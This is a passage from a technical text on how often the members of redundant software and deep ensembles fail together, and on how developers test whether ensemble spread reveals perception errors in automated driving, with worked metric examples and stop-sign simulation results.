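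The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded only that redundancy may help less than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton, who found that using several versions can still be worthwhile when their failures are correlated.

### The probability of failing together

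Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, had already built a model around harder and easier inputs. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of an input x, meaning the share of all programs people might write for the task that fail on x. If developers pick two programs at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

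P(one fails) = E[θ]

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If failures were independent, the probability that two members both fail would be only (E[θ])². The excess over this value is the variance of the difficulty θ, so failures are independent only if all inputs are equally hard.

The model fits a deep ensemble even better than it fits software, because the ensemble's members are a random sample of the networks that one training procedure could produce with different seeds. These networks take the place of the possible programs. The difficulty of an image is the share of training runs that would get it wrong. Different seeds make the members' errors independent on any single image, but their errors still tend to coincide across images because the same images are hard for most training runs.

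Suppose that each member of a five-member ensemble fails with a probability of 0.001 on 99% of images and 0.5 on the remaining 1%. Its overall failure rate is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.006. Two members fail together at a rate of 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5², or about 0.0025, which is about 70 times the rate under independence (0.006², or 0.000036). All five fail together at a rate of about 0.0003. The other four members therefore share about 5% of any one member's failures, compared with about one in a billion under independence.

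In this example, at least one member disagrees in the other 95% of cases, so the spread is still useful. It is much less useful if 0.5% of images mislead the network from every training run and the failure probability is 0.001 on all the others. One member again fails at a rate of 0.006, but all five members now share 83% of its failures. Doubling the ensemble to ten members would cut the shared portion from 5% to 0.2% in the first example but leave it at 83% in the second. To find out which example their own detector resembles, developers have to count how many members get each object wrong in a set of labelled images.

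A majority vote can be more likely to fail than a single program. Eckhardt and Lee show that if more than half of the possible programs fail on an input, each pair of programs added to the vote makes a wrong majority more likely.

The members of an ensemble can all be wrong and still disagree. If five members label an unfamiliar trailer "bridge", "building", "lorry", "wall" and "bus", the spread is large. It is small only if the wrong outputs agree. For some errors, members that are all wrong always agree. A choice between "stop sign" and "no stop sign" has only one wrong answer, and if every member misses a pedestrian, there are no detections to compare.

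### How alike neural networks err

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help …?*, trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They computed the correlation between the two networks' failures, which is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if both networks fail on the same images. When failures are rare, the correlation roughly equals the share of one network's failures that the other repeats. With the same training data, it was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs. Using a different architecture or a different way of drawing the initial weights left the correlation almost unchanged. Using separate training data lowered it to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs.

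They also sorted the test images into eight equal groups by the entropy of the two networks' outputs. In the two groups with the lowest entropy, where the networks were most confident, the correlation was at least 0.94 in every configuration. In the group with the highest entropy, it lay between 0.23 and 0.45. So if one network was confident and wrong, the other was almost always wrong too. (Some of these cases may be images with a wrong label.)

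Even a weak correlation between subsystems' errors greatly increases the data needed to prove safety through redundancy. In the most favourable case that Gottschalk and colleagues considered, direct proof of better-than-human perception takes 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Two independent subsystems would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of only 0.01 raises it to 37 billion. Showing that the correlation is low enough takes about as many frames as the direct test. Butler and Finelli had similarly concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence for software at the very low failure rates that such systems require.

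Larger networks behave similarly. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) changed one thing at a time in an image classifier trained on ImageNet, such as the seed, the data order, the optimiser or the architecture. They measured error consistency, which is 0 if two networks share errors only as often as chance predicts and 1 if their errors fall on exactly the same images. It was around 0.7 whatever they changed. They then compared 11 very different models. On 11.5% of the images, all the models or all but one were wrong, and on 46% all or all but one were right. Removing these two groups from the test set lowered the error consistency, in many cases to nearly zero. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this drop, since the remaining images differ less in difficulty. Wrong labels explained only a small part of the effect.

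For object detectors, the choice of architecture seems to matter more. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator and counted both missed objects and false detections as errors. Averaged over images, the first detector was wrong on 19% of objects, and all five were wrong on the same 4.4%. If all five had erred independently at the first detector's rate, they would have shared errors on only about 0.03%. Two small detectors from the same design family (YOLO) were both wrong on 15 to 16% of objects, while for pairs of unrelated design the shared error rate was as low as 7%. Part of that gap comes from differences in accuracy, because a better detector has fewer errors to share.

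These studies mostly count failures without recording whether the members gave the same wrong answer. Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) looked at both in *Ten Architectures, One Error*. They trained ten classifiers, from a random forest to recent deep networks, to recognise crops and other land cover in an aerial image with 204 colour bands. In one run, all ten were wrong on 1,779 of 39,191 test pixels, and 83% of the wrong answers on these pixels confused the same two classes in the same direction. When the team repeated the training with four other seeds, all ten classifiers still got most of these pixels wrong. Faghih and colleagues attribute this to the two classes having nearly the same colours, which would make it a limit of the sensor. If so, the classifiers' scores may still have been low where their labels agreed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the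 same tendency in language models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer in 42% of cases on one collection of questions, where random choice would give 13%, and in 60% on another.

Some evidence suggests that more accurate models make more similar errors. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, the overlap between two classifiers' errors averaged 0.47 over all pairs, but 0.54 among the four most accurate classifiers, which were of four different kinds. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports the same trend. The evidence for vision is thin, since it comes from a single farmland scene, but the trend has a simple explanation. Better training first removes errors on images that only some training runs get wrong, leaving those that nearly all of them get wrong. The number of shared errors can therefore fall even as they make up a larger fraction of all errors.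 An improved ensemble would then make fewer mistakes, but its spread would reveal a smaller fraction of them.

Adding more models brings diminishing returns for the same reason. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 across families. By one statistical measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

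### Members that overlook the same evidence

*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model inherited its errors. In the extreme case, all members of an ensemble use the same pretrained encoder, a network with frozen weights that converts each image into a list of features. *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) tests such an ensemble in a simulation where a robot pushes a T-shaped block. Three separately trained predictors use the features of the last three images and the robot's action to predict the features of the next image. Another small network estimates the block's position from the features, so the ensemble's spread can be compared with the real error.

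Under familiar conditions, the spread tracked the error one step ahead fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.56. Khan and Šiljak then changed the physics mid-run. The table gives each quantity as a multiple of its value in an identical run without the change. The last column measures how far the predicted image was from the actual one.

| Change | Position error | Spread | Prediction against next image |
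|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 0.77 | 2.08 |
| More friction | 1.45 | 1.07 | 1.30 |
| Sudden shove | 11.2 | 1.00 | 5.08 |

On the slippery floor, the error nearly tripled while the spread fell by about a quarter. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. No predictor could have foreseen the shove, but two steps later, when the displaced block was visible, the spread was still lower than normal (0.74). The spread rose most, by 13%, after a lighting change that did not affect the physics.

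The frozen features contained evidence of the slippery floor, since a separate classifier could detect it with an AUROC of 0.77, but the predictors did not use that evidence. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier images with copies of the current one, which removes all visible motion, the prediction error changed by less than 3%. The training data had contained only one level of friction, so the predictors could fit the data without learning how the block responds to a push. Khan and Šiljak argue that a more diverse ensemble would not help, because members that all ignore the block's motion cannot disagree about it. That is plausible, but they have not tested it. The study covers one task and three members, which were trained far less than the published predictor they imitate, although that predictor also ignored the motion.

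Members can also learn similar functions without sharing any weights. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, discussed earlier, measured how much more probability an ensemble gives to the correct labels than a single network does. The gain is about 20% in classic vision tests, but it was below 1% for graph classification, and ten members did no better than five. When the ensemble estimated traffic speeds on a road network, its uncertainty was low almost everywhere, including far from the measured points. The paper's explanation is that each layer of a graph network averages information over neighbouring points, which smooths out the differences between members. Few detectors are graph networks, but the result shows that different seeds alone do not guarantee different functions.

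The evidence for very large networks comes mainly from the language models of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues. Their spread shrank with size, but more slowly than the error left after averaging, so a smaller spread does not necessarily mean that an ensemble is worse at detecting its own errors. Andreas (2021) suggested, without measurements, that the spread could also vanish for a less harmful reason: networks may learn to give nearly equal scores to all classes on unfamiliar inputs. One could still detect the problem from the entropy of the averaged prediction, as in Young's collapse theorem.

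Deliberately manipulated images can also cause shared errors, because an alteration that misleads one network often misleads others trained for the same task. An ensemble still offers some protection. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) found that a group of sign classifiers handled manipulated inputs better than a single classifier, particularly when the vote took into account the members' confidence and the severity of possible mistakes. That result concerns the voted answer rather than the spread, and a small spread does not prove that an image has not been manipulated.

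### Remedies

In the experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues, separate training data lowered the correlation more than a different architecture or different initial weights did. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) reports a similar result. Training one architecture on a restyled version of ImageNet made its errors differ more than switching to another architecture did. But a lower correlation does not always mean fewer shared errors. In the experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues, the networks with separate data were less accurate, 66% instead of 72% on the photographs. These accuracies and the correlations imply that both networks were wrong on about 26% of the photographs, compared with 22% when they shared their data. For letters, the figure was about 6.5% either way. Developers therefore gain most from separate data if they have enough to keep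 each member accurate. If both data sets were recorded in summer, neither member will have been trained on snow.

Using different sensors is meant to reduce errors that arise from what one sensor cannot record. Gottschalk and colleagues imitated this by giving each network a different view of three-dimensional digits, with up to five views. This reduced the correlation more efficiently than their other methods, but the networks were still far from independent. In the driving simulator, Nagao and Machida gave one detector the images of five cameras mounted within 60 centimetres of the centre line. All five outputs were wrong on 9.7% of objects, more than twice the 4.4% for five detectors sharing one camera. Neighbouring cameras record almost the same scene, and the detector's own weaknesses stay the same. Camera, radar and laser scanner differ far more in their physics, but neither experiment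 tested such a combination. The drawback of using different sensors, as described earlier, is that the spread then also includes the differences between what they can detect.

Developers can also penalise shared errors during training. In one version that Gottschalk and colleagues tried, when one network gets a training image wrong, the loss rises with the probability that the other network assigns to the same wrong answer. Such penalties could reduce the average correlation to zero, but they made the individual networks worse, and committees of up to five networks remained far less reliable than committees of independent networks would be. However it is tuned, the penalty acts only on errors in the training images, so it cannot directly prevent the members from failing alike in conditions that those images do not contain.

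The remaining option is a check that does not depend on the members' outputs. A common one measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images and raises an alarm if the distance is large. It can respond to an unfamiliar vehicle even if all members classify it as a car. However, it measures only appearance. Khan and Šiljak point out that a change in friction does not change the image, so this check would miss their slippery floor. If it uses features from an encoder the members share, it also misses whatever that encoder discards. It will sometimes reject correct detections too, because an unusual image is not necessarily a difficult one.

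Comparing predictions with what happens next can reveal some of these mistakes. In the robot experiment, the difference between the predicted and the actual next image doubled on the slippery floor while the spread fell. A vehicle could similarly compare a car's position in the next frame with the position its tracker predicted. However, this warning comes only after the next observation, and it requires an earlier prediction. A pedestrian whom the detector has missed in every frame has no track, so only another source of information, such as a second sensor, can reveal the error.

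## Testing whether the spread points to errors

The share of errors that all members make together differs between detectors, so developers have to test on labelled data whether the spread reveals their own ensemble's errors. Because no data set lists the correct uncertainty of an image, most measures of uncertainty quality compare the estimates with the actual errors across a whole data set, as *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) points out. One correct detection with a large spread does not show that the estimate is bad.

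### The test procedure

Developers need labelled recordings that they have not used for training or for choosing settings such as the grouping method. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so developers should set aside whole drives for the test set rather than single frames. They then run the ensemble, merge the boxes, compare each merged detection with the labels and record its spread.

Testers should define a wrong output before the test. A common rule accepts a detection if it has the same class as a labelled object and overlaps it with an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5. This rule treats a box with an IoU of 0.49 and a detection of a non-existent pedestrian as equally wrong. The spread of the box coordinates may reveal misplaced boxes, and the spread of the scores may reveal non-existent objects, so it helps to count the two kinds of error separately. For distances,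 the test uses the error in metres instead of a right-or-wrong rule.

The resulting list gives each detection's spread and whether the detection was correct. It can show whether wrong detections have a larger spread than correct ones, and whether the size of the uncertainty matches the size or frequency of the errors. If inputs are also labeled as familiar or unfamiliar, it can show whether the spread is larger on unfamiliar inputs. An ensemble can do well on one of these three tests and badly on another, though papers often treat them as a single test.

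### Ranking errors above correct outputs

Suppose a test yields the ten detections below. The spread is the standard deviation of the members' scores.

| Detection | Mean score | Spread | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.30 | No |
| B | 0.62 | 0.24 | Yes |
| C | 0.48 | 0.21 | No |
| D | 0.80 | 0.15 | Yes |
| E | 0.71 | 0.12 | Yes |
| F | 0.90 | 0.08 | Yes |
| G | 0.88 | 0.06 | Yes |
| H | 0.93 | 0.04 | Yes |
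| I | 0.91 | 0.02 | No |
| J | 0.97 | 0.01 | Yes |

The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a larger spread than a randomly chosen correct one. Three wrong and seven correct detections form 21 pairs. A has a larger spread than all seven correct detections, C has a larger spread than six of them, and I, which looks like a shared error, exceeds only J. That makes 14 of 21 pairs, an AUROC of 0.67. (A tie would count as half a pair.)

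An error-rejection curve shows the error rate as the software rejects detections in order of decreasing spread. At the start, three of the ten detections are wrong, or 30%. After the software has rejected A, B and C, one of the remaining seven is wrong, or 14%. The error rate then rises, reaching 25% after six rejections, because I is still among the remaining four. A perfect ranking would reach zero after three rejections. The area between the actual curve and the perfect one is called AUSE, and smaller is better.

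The area under the error-rejection curve depends on a model's accuracy as well as on how well it ranks its errors, and so do related measures such as the share of pixels it can keep at a fixed error rate. In the driving-scene test by Lafage and colleagues, the deep ensemble could keep 98.5% of pixels at an error rate of 5%, compared with 97.0% for Packed-Ensembles and 95.0% for Masksembles. But the deep ensemble also labelled the scenes best before any pixels were rejected, so these figures alone do not show that it ranks its errors better.

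The precision of an AUROC depends mainly on the number of wrong detections, because they are usually rarer than correct ones. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% margin of about ±0.10 with 30 wrong detections and many correct ones, and about ±0.03 with 300. These margins assume that detections are independent. A billboard that the ensemble mistakes for a lorry in 40 successive frames is closer to one error than to 40, so developers should estimate the margin by resampling whole drives.

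### Does the size of the uncertainty match the errors?

Multiplying every spread by ten would leave the AUROC unchanged, because the AUROC depends only on how the spreads are ranked. In *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2019) note that a model can have a perfect AUSE even if its uncertainties are consistently too small. They therefore also check how often prediction intervals contain the true value.

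In the earlier example, the car's estimated distance was 20.0 metres, with a total standard deviation of 0.56 metres. If the errors are normally distributed, a 90% interval extends 1.64 standard deviations either way, from 19.1 to 20.9 metres. The interval has to use the total variance, because the spread alone, 0.24 metres, would give 19.6 to 20.4 metres and ignore the noise that the members predict. If 90% intervals contain only 70% of the true distances in the test set, the standard deviations are too small. Gustafsson and colleagues repeat the comparison for 100 confidence levels and measure the area between actual and intended coverage.

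Coverage does not measure how far the true values lie outside the intervals. For that, Sicking and colleagues describe normalised residuals, which divide each error by its estimated standard deviation. If the car is really 23 metres away, the error is 3 metres and the estimated standard deviation is 0.56 metres, giving a normalised residual of 5.4, which should almost never occur under a normal distribution. They also mention the expected tail loss, which focuses on the worst cases and suits safety work better than an average.

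The usual measure for scores is the expected calibration error. This is the average gap between the mean score and the share of correct detections in each score bin, weighted by the number of detections in the bin. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* describes a version that also bins boxes by position and size, which can reveal overconfidence about small objects.

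*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) warns that a useless score can be perfectly calibrated. If 80% of detections are correct and the detector gives every one a score of 0.8, the calibration error is zero, but the AUROC is 0.5. The Brier score and log loss do not reward such a score. Mutual information is not a probability, so it has no calibration error. Developers can only check whether detections with higher mutual information are wrong more often, and by how much.

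### Does the spread flag unfamiliar inputs?

This test needs labels that show which inputs are unfamiliar, whether or not the output is wrong. *U-SEG* uses pairs of street scenes that are identical except that one contains an added object from outside the class list. The uncertainty should be higher for the scene with the object. Such pairs prevent the common mistake of using unfamiliar images that are also darker or more crowded, so that the test measures darkness or crowding instead of unfamiliarity.

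A larger spread on unfamiliar inputs does not guarantee a better ranking of errors. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) used three networks with different seeds to outline brain tumours in 271 cases. Artificial blur raised the networks' disagreement by about 31%, and a simulated brightness distortion raised it by about 23%, several times the change in a single network's confidence. But the AUROC for finding wrongly labelled points fell slightly, from about 0.87 to 0.86. The disagreement was better at indicating degraded scans than at locating segmentation errors.

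### Baselines

A good AUROC for the spread does not justify an ensemble if a method that needs less computation does as well. Every test should compare the spread with four baselines: the score of a single network, the ensemble's mean score, the entropy of its averaged prediction (the total entropy), and the score of one larger network that needs as much computation as the whole ensemble.

In the ten-detection example, ranking by lowest mean score puts errors C and A above all seven correct detections, and error I above two of them, H and J. This orders 16 of the 21 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.67 for the spread. Total entropy gives the same order as the mean score. Averaging the members may have helped here, but their spread is a worse indicator of errors than their mean score.

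The ensemble's mean score, entropy and spread all rank the same detections, so their AUROCs are directly comparable. A single network produces a different set of detections, with different errors. If those errors are easier to spot, the network can have a higher AUROC than the ensemble and still leave more of them after filtering. Developers comparing the two systems should therefore also count the wrong detections per frame that remain when both keep the same number of correct ones.

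Distance is another useful baseline for driving. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), a study of three-dimensional detectors under changed conditions, includes a simple model that makes the variance of each box parameter a linear function of the object's distance. Distant objects have fewer pixels or laser points, so detectors err more often on them and ensemble members probably disagree more. The spread can therefore reach a good AUROC just by rising with distance, which the vehicle already estimates. Computing the AUROC separately for objects at 0 to 20 metres, 20 to 40 metres and so on shows whether the spread adds information beyond distance.

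### The benchmarks that made the ensemble's reputation

Ovadia and colleagues compared ten-member deep ensembles with several other methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. The table gives the calibration error over the distorted versions. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the versions exceeded. They corrected the calibrated network's scores using undistorted images.

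| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Calibrated single network | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

The ensemble's advantage was largest where the distortion did the most damage, but every method's estimates got worse as the images became less like the training data. The limits were clearer in a test that mixed gene sequences from known and unknown bacteria. Even for the ensemble, the best method, fewer than 65% of the outputs with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct.

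Gustafsson and colleagues compared ensembles with dropout on driving scenes. They trained networks only on computer-generated scenes and tested them on real ones, with 1,000 images for estimating depth and 500 for labelling pixels (segmentation). They trained 33 depth networks and 26 segmentation networks to repeat the test with different sets of members. For depth, ensembles ranked errors better than dropout at every size. Their interval coverage also improved with more members, while dropout's got worse. For segmentation, the ensemble went from clear overconfidence to slight underconfidence as members were added, and then levelled off.

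*Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, a 2020 study by Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, uses measures closer to what a vehicle needs. An output counts as certain if its confidence is above a threshold. The remaining error rate is the share of all outputs that are certain but wrong, and the remaining accuracy rate is the share that are certain and correct. If the software rejects A, B and C in the ten-detection example, the rates are 10% and 60%. Because both rates are shares of all outputs, a method that rejects nearly everything gets a low remaining accuracy rate.

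One study tested seven-member ensembles, 100 dropout passes and three single-pass methods on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The ensemble gave the best trade-off between remaining error and remaining accuracy on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the remaining error rate could fall from almost 12% to 2% if developers accepted a remaining accuracy of 75%. On traffic signs, the ordinary confidence score of a small network did surprisingly well, but its curve ended early, so the other methods could reach a lower error rate. The score of a larger network was much less useful on CIFAR-10. A weak baseline can therefore make an ensemble look more valuable than it is, and choosing a different network can reverse that impression.

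All three benchmarks mainly evaluated the averaged prediction or the total uncertainty. Their results support using an ensemble but do not show that the estimates are better because of disagreement among its members.

### Is the ensemble needed?

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as 1 − Σ p(c)², which is 0.18 for two classes with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. With this measure, the uncertainty of the averaged prediction equals the members' average uncertainty plus the spread, which is the variance of their probabilities summed over the classes.

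Abe and colleagues trained five-member ensembles of each of ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, then tested them on the original test images, newly collected images and distorted images. The spread was larger on the new and distorted images, as expected. But among images with the same average member uncertainty, the spread was almost the same on all three kinds, so it added little information about the change in the images. In a small problem where exact Bayesian inference was feasible, the variance was higher on unfamiliar inputs even when the average uncertainty was the same. They therefore advise against treating ensemble members as true posterior samples.

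They also compared an ensemble of four ResNet18 networks with one wider network. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on the original images and 0.210 on newly collected ones. For each image, they calculated how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single ResNet18. The two helped largely on the same images, with a correlation between their improvements of 0.81 on the original images and 0.76 on the new ones.

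Ovadia and colleagues had found, by contrast, that single networks with twice as many filters per layer were no better calibrated than normal ones under medium and strong distortion. The two findings are compatible. Doubling the filters only roughly quadruples the weights, whereas the ensemble had ten members, and Ovadia and colleagues did not match the wide networks to the ensemble's accuracy. Abe and colleagues concede that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward, and they still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve a model. Their changed images contained only known classes, so their result does not settle whether the spread adds more for objects outside the class list.

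### Does disagreement add anything to total entropy?

Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, ask whether total entropy or mutual information, the part of that entropy due to disagreement, ranks errors better. Their motivation is screening videos for deepfakes, where people can check only a small part of a detector's decisions. The study uses simulated data and no trained detector.

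Each simulated case belongs to one of two classes. A member's logit is the sum of the correct signal (+1 or −1), an ambiguity shared by all members with a standard deviation of 0.5, and noise of its own. The noise's standard deviation is 0.3 in ordinary cases and up to six times that in the 40% of cases that represent changed conditions. Bernardino and Aparicio varied the ensemble from 3 to 50 members and ran 200 simulated studies for each of 40 settings, with about 15,000 cases per study. They measured the share of all errors that fell among the 10% of cases with the highest uncertainty.

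The ensembles were wrong in 2.3 to 9.7% of cases. In all 40 settings, a smaller share of the errors was identified using disagreement between members than using total entropy, with a gap of 13 to 65 percentage points. Where the noise differed most between conditions, the gap was 13 points for ensembles of three members and 57 points for ensembles of fifty.

For example, suppose three members give one object scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, and another object 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54. The mutual information is 0.078 nats for the first object and 0.0005 for the second, so ranking by disagreement puts the first far above the second. But the first object's mean score is 0.88, while the second's is 0.52, which is close to chance. Total entropy is 0.37 nats for the first and 0.69 for the second, so it ranks the second object higher, which is the more sensible order for finding errors.

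The spread might still help find errors when combined with the mean. For ensembles that average logits, Bernardino and Aparicio prove that once the mean is known, the spread can change the probability of error only by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/M, where M is the number of members. If the noise is three times as strong in changed conditions, their formula allows a change of at most 22 percentage points with three members, 7 with ten and 1.3 with fifty. Adding members makes the estimate of the spread more precise, but it also averages away the noise that made the spread informative. In the simulations, which averaged probabilities instead, a score combining the mean and the spread found at most 3.7 percentage points more of the errors than total entropy did.

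This outcome is partly a result of how the simulation was designed. Changed conditions only add noise that is independent between members, so averaging removes most of the harm. On a real unfamiliar object, the members may disagree and their average may also be badly wrong, and the spread would then be more useful for detecting errors. The study gives a strong reason to report total entropy beside every result for mutual information, though it does not settle the question for perception.

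### Recent comparisons for detection and segmentation

Yang and colleagues compared a single detector with five dropout passes and a five-member ensemble on real street scenes, with and without artificial fog that limits visibility to 150 metres. In the table, probabilistic detection quality (PDQ) combines detection accuracy with the quality of the estimated uncertainty about class and box position. Higher accuracy and PDQ are better, as is lower calibration error.

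| Method | Accuracy (mAP), clear / fog | Calibration error (%), clear / fog | PDQ, clear / fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single detector | 37.8 / 26.1 | 11.8 / 17.1 | 9.4 / 9.5 |
| Dropout | 38.5 / 26.4 | 10.9 / 14.6 | 18.9 / 17.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 38.8 / 26.4 | 9.8 / 12.1 | 19.3 / 17.5 |

The ensemble is hardly more accurate, but its scores are better calibrated, especially in fog. PDQ doubles partly because the single detector outputs no uncertainty about box position and automatically loses points for that. A fairer comparison would give the single detector's boxes a fixed variance, estimated on held-out images. All five ensemble members shared a frozen encoder, so fully separate detectors might do better. None of the three measures tests whether the spread tends to be larger for wrong detections than for correct ones.

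For segmentation, *U-SEG* tested 39 configurations on real and simulated street scenes. It used dropout, altered copies of the image and earlier video frames to obtain several predictions, but did not include deep ensembles. Compared with a single pass of the same network, the results ranged from gains of about 75% to large losses, depending on the data, the network and the task. A single pass was adequate for some tasks.

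*Lost in the Folds* (2026) compares deep ensembles with ensembles of networks trained on different parts of the data, as in cross-validation, for segmenting medical images. The two types were about equally accurate, but the deep ensembles were better calibrated and better at identifying failed segmentations. Under changed conditions, neither type was consistently better. An advantage measured on familiar data may therefore disappear in the conditions for which developers want the ensemble.

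### Errors that the list of detections omits or invents

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 labelled pedestrians, and the ensemble finds 700 of them and reports 50 that do not exist. The list of detections has 750 rows, so the 300 missed pedestrians do not affect the AUROC. Other measures also leave out missed objects. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) computes its rejection curve only over detections and its Brier score only over correct detections, so the Brier score also ignores false boxes. Developers should therefore report, next to every such figure, how many objects the ensemble missed and how many of the missed objects at least one member had found before the vote.

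Missing labels cause the opposite problem. If detection I in the ten-detection example is a real car that the annotators overlooked, it counts as a confident error although the ensemble was right. Correcting this one label raises the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.94. Evaluators should look at the images behind the most confident errors, but correcting only those labels would make the spread seem better at identifying errors than it is. The check should therefore include a random sample of the other detections.

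The result also holds only for conditions like those in the test set. In new conditions, a fixed uncertainty threshold may fail even if the AUROC stays high. The list does not distinguish a false box on the pavement from one in the vehicle's path, so a spread that ranks detection errors well may still predict driving failures poorly.

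## Finding the conditions in which a perception element is weak

Besides testing the spread on labelled data, developers need to find out which conditions make their perception element fail. They systematically vary conditions such as fog, lighting and how much of an object is hidden, run the ensemble in each combination, and record the mean score and the spread. They can use the resulting map to decide where to set the limits of the operational design domain (ODD) and which data to collect.

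The list of conditions should start from a possible hazard. Patel and Jung (2025), in *Uncertainty Representation in a SOTIF-Related Use Case with Dempster-Shafer Theory*, examine a car overtaking a cyclist on a country road in rain and patchy fog. They name the triggering condition (fog adds noise to the laser scanner's data), the weakness it activates (too little foggy training data) and the possible result (the car misjudges the cyclist's position). They then rank the conditions with a variance-based sensitivity analysis, which estimates how much each condition contributes to the variation in the output.

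### The stop-sign experiments

Vassilev and colleagues mapped the conditions in which perception is weak for one task, stopping at a stop sign. In the driving simulator CARLA, a car approaches the sign at a constant 30 miles per hour while five detectors (YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR) process its camera images. All five were trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and none on simulator images.

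The stopping distance in metres is the distance covered during the reaction time plus the braking distance:

s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f)

Here s is the speed in kilometres per hour, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyres and road. At 30 miles per hour (48.3 km/h), with a reaction time of one second and f = 0.75 for dry asphalt, this gives 13.4 + 12.4 = 25.8 metres. The experiments use 25.55 metres. To pass, the mean of the five scores has to reach 0.75 before the car is 25.55 metres from the sign, and then stay at or above 0.75.

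Scores below 0.20 count as zero, which makes the test stricter. If one detector misses the sign, the other four must average at least 0.94 to pass. If two miss it, the mean cannot exceed 0.60, which is too low to pass, so at least four of the five detectors have to find the sign.

The first set has 972 scenarios, which combine three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height (3⁵ = 243 combinations) with four degrees of occlusion, from a fully visible sign to a heavily obscured one. The second set has 1,056 scenarios with more extreme weather and more obstacles, such as trees, poles and pedestrians. It also includes signs with graffiti, misleading patches or altered colours.

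Fog and sun height had the largest effects among the weather conditions. More fog lowered YOLOv8's score at every degree of occlusion, and its scores varied most in dense fog with the sun at its lowest setting. In the first set, that setting is 10° below the horizon, so the result reflects darkness more than glare. The table lists the scenarios that Vassilev and colleagues describe in detail, and its last column gives the approximate distance at which the mean finally passed 0.75.

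| Scenario | Mean at 25.55 m | Passes 0.75 at |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, ambulance partly hides sign | about 0 | 13.5 m |
| Night, heavy rain, ambulance | about 0 | 12.5 m |
| Day, heavy rain, ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Night, rain, fog, ambulance | about 0 | 11–12 m |
| Low sun, heaviest rain, fog, tree | 0.70 | 8 m |
| Clear day, altered sign | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Dusk, altered sign | 0.40 | 8 m |
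| Low sun, dense fog, altered sign | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

All eight scenarios fail. In the four with the ambulance, bad weather delays detection by only one or two metres, so the ambulance is the main cause of failure. A developer who looked only at the rainy night might have blamed the weather. The altered sign passes the threshold earlier in dense fog than on a clear day, which suggests that the effects of separate conditions are not simply additive.

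### Reading the mean and the spread together

Vassilev and colleagues also drove a real car towards a stop sign with a person standing partly in front of it. A human driver stayed in control, and the five detectors processed the camera images.

The mean score rose above 0.75 at about 28 metres from the sign and stayed high, with a small spread, until about 12 metres. Near 10 metres it fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 while the spread widened. It rose above 0.75 again at about 7 metres, close to the stopping distance of about 6 metres at 10 miles per hour. At a mean of 0.15 the five scores add up to 0.75, and scores below 0.20 count as zero, so at most three detectors can still have reported the sign. The wide spread shows that the detectors did not all stop detecting the sign at the same time. A planner that used only the latest mean might have stopped braking, although the sign had been clear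 a few metres earlier.

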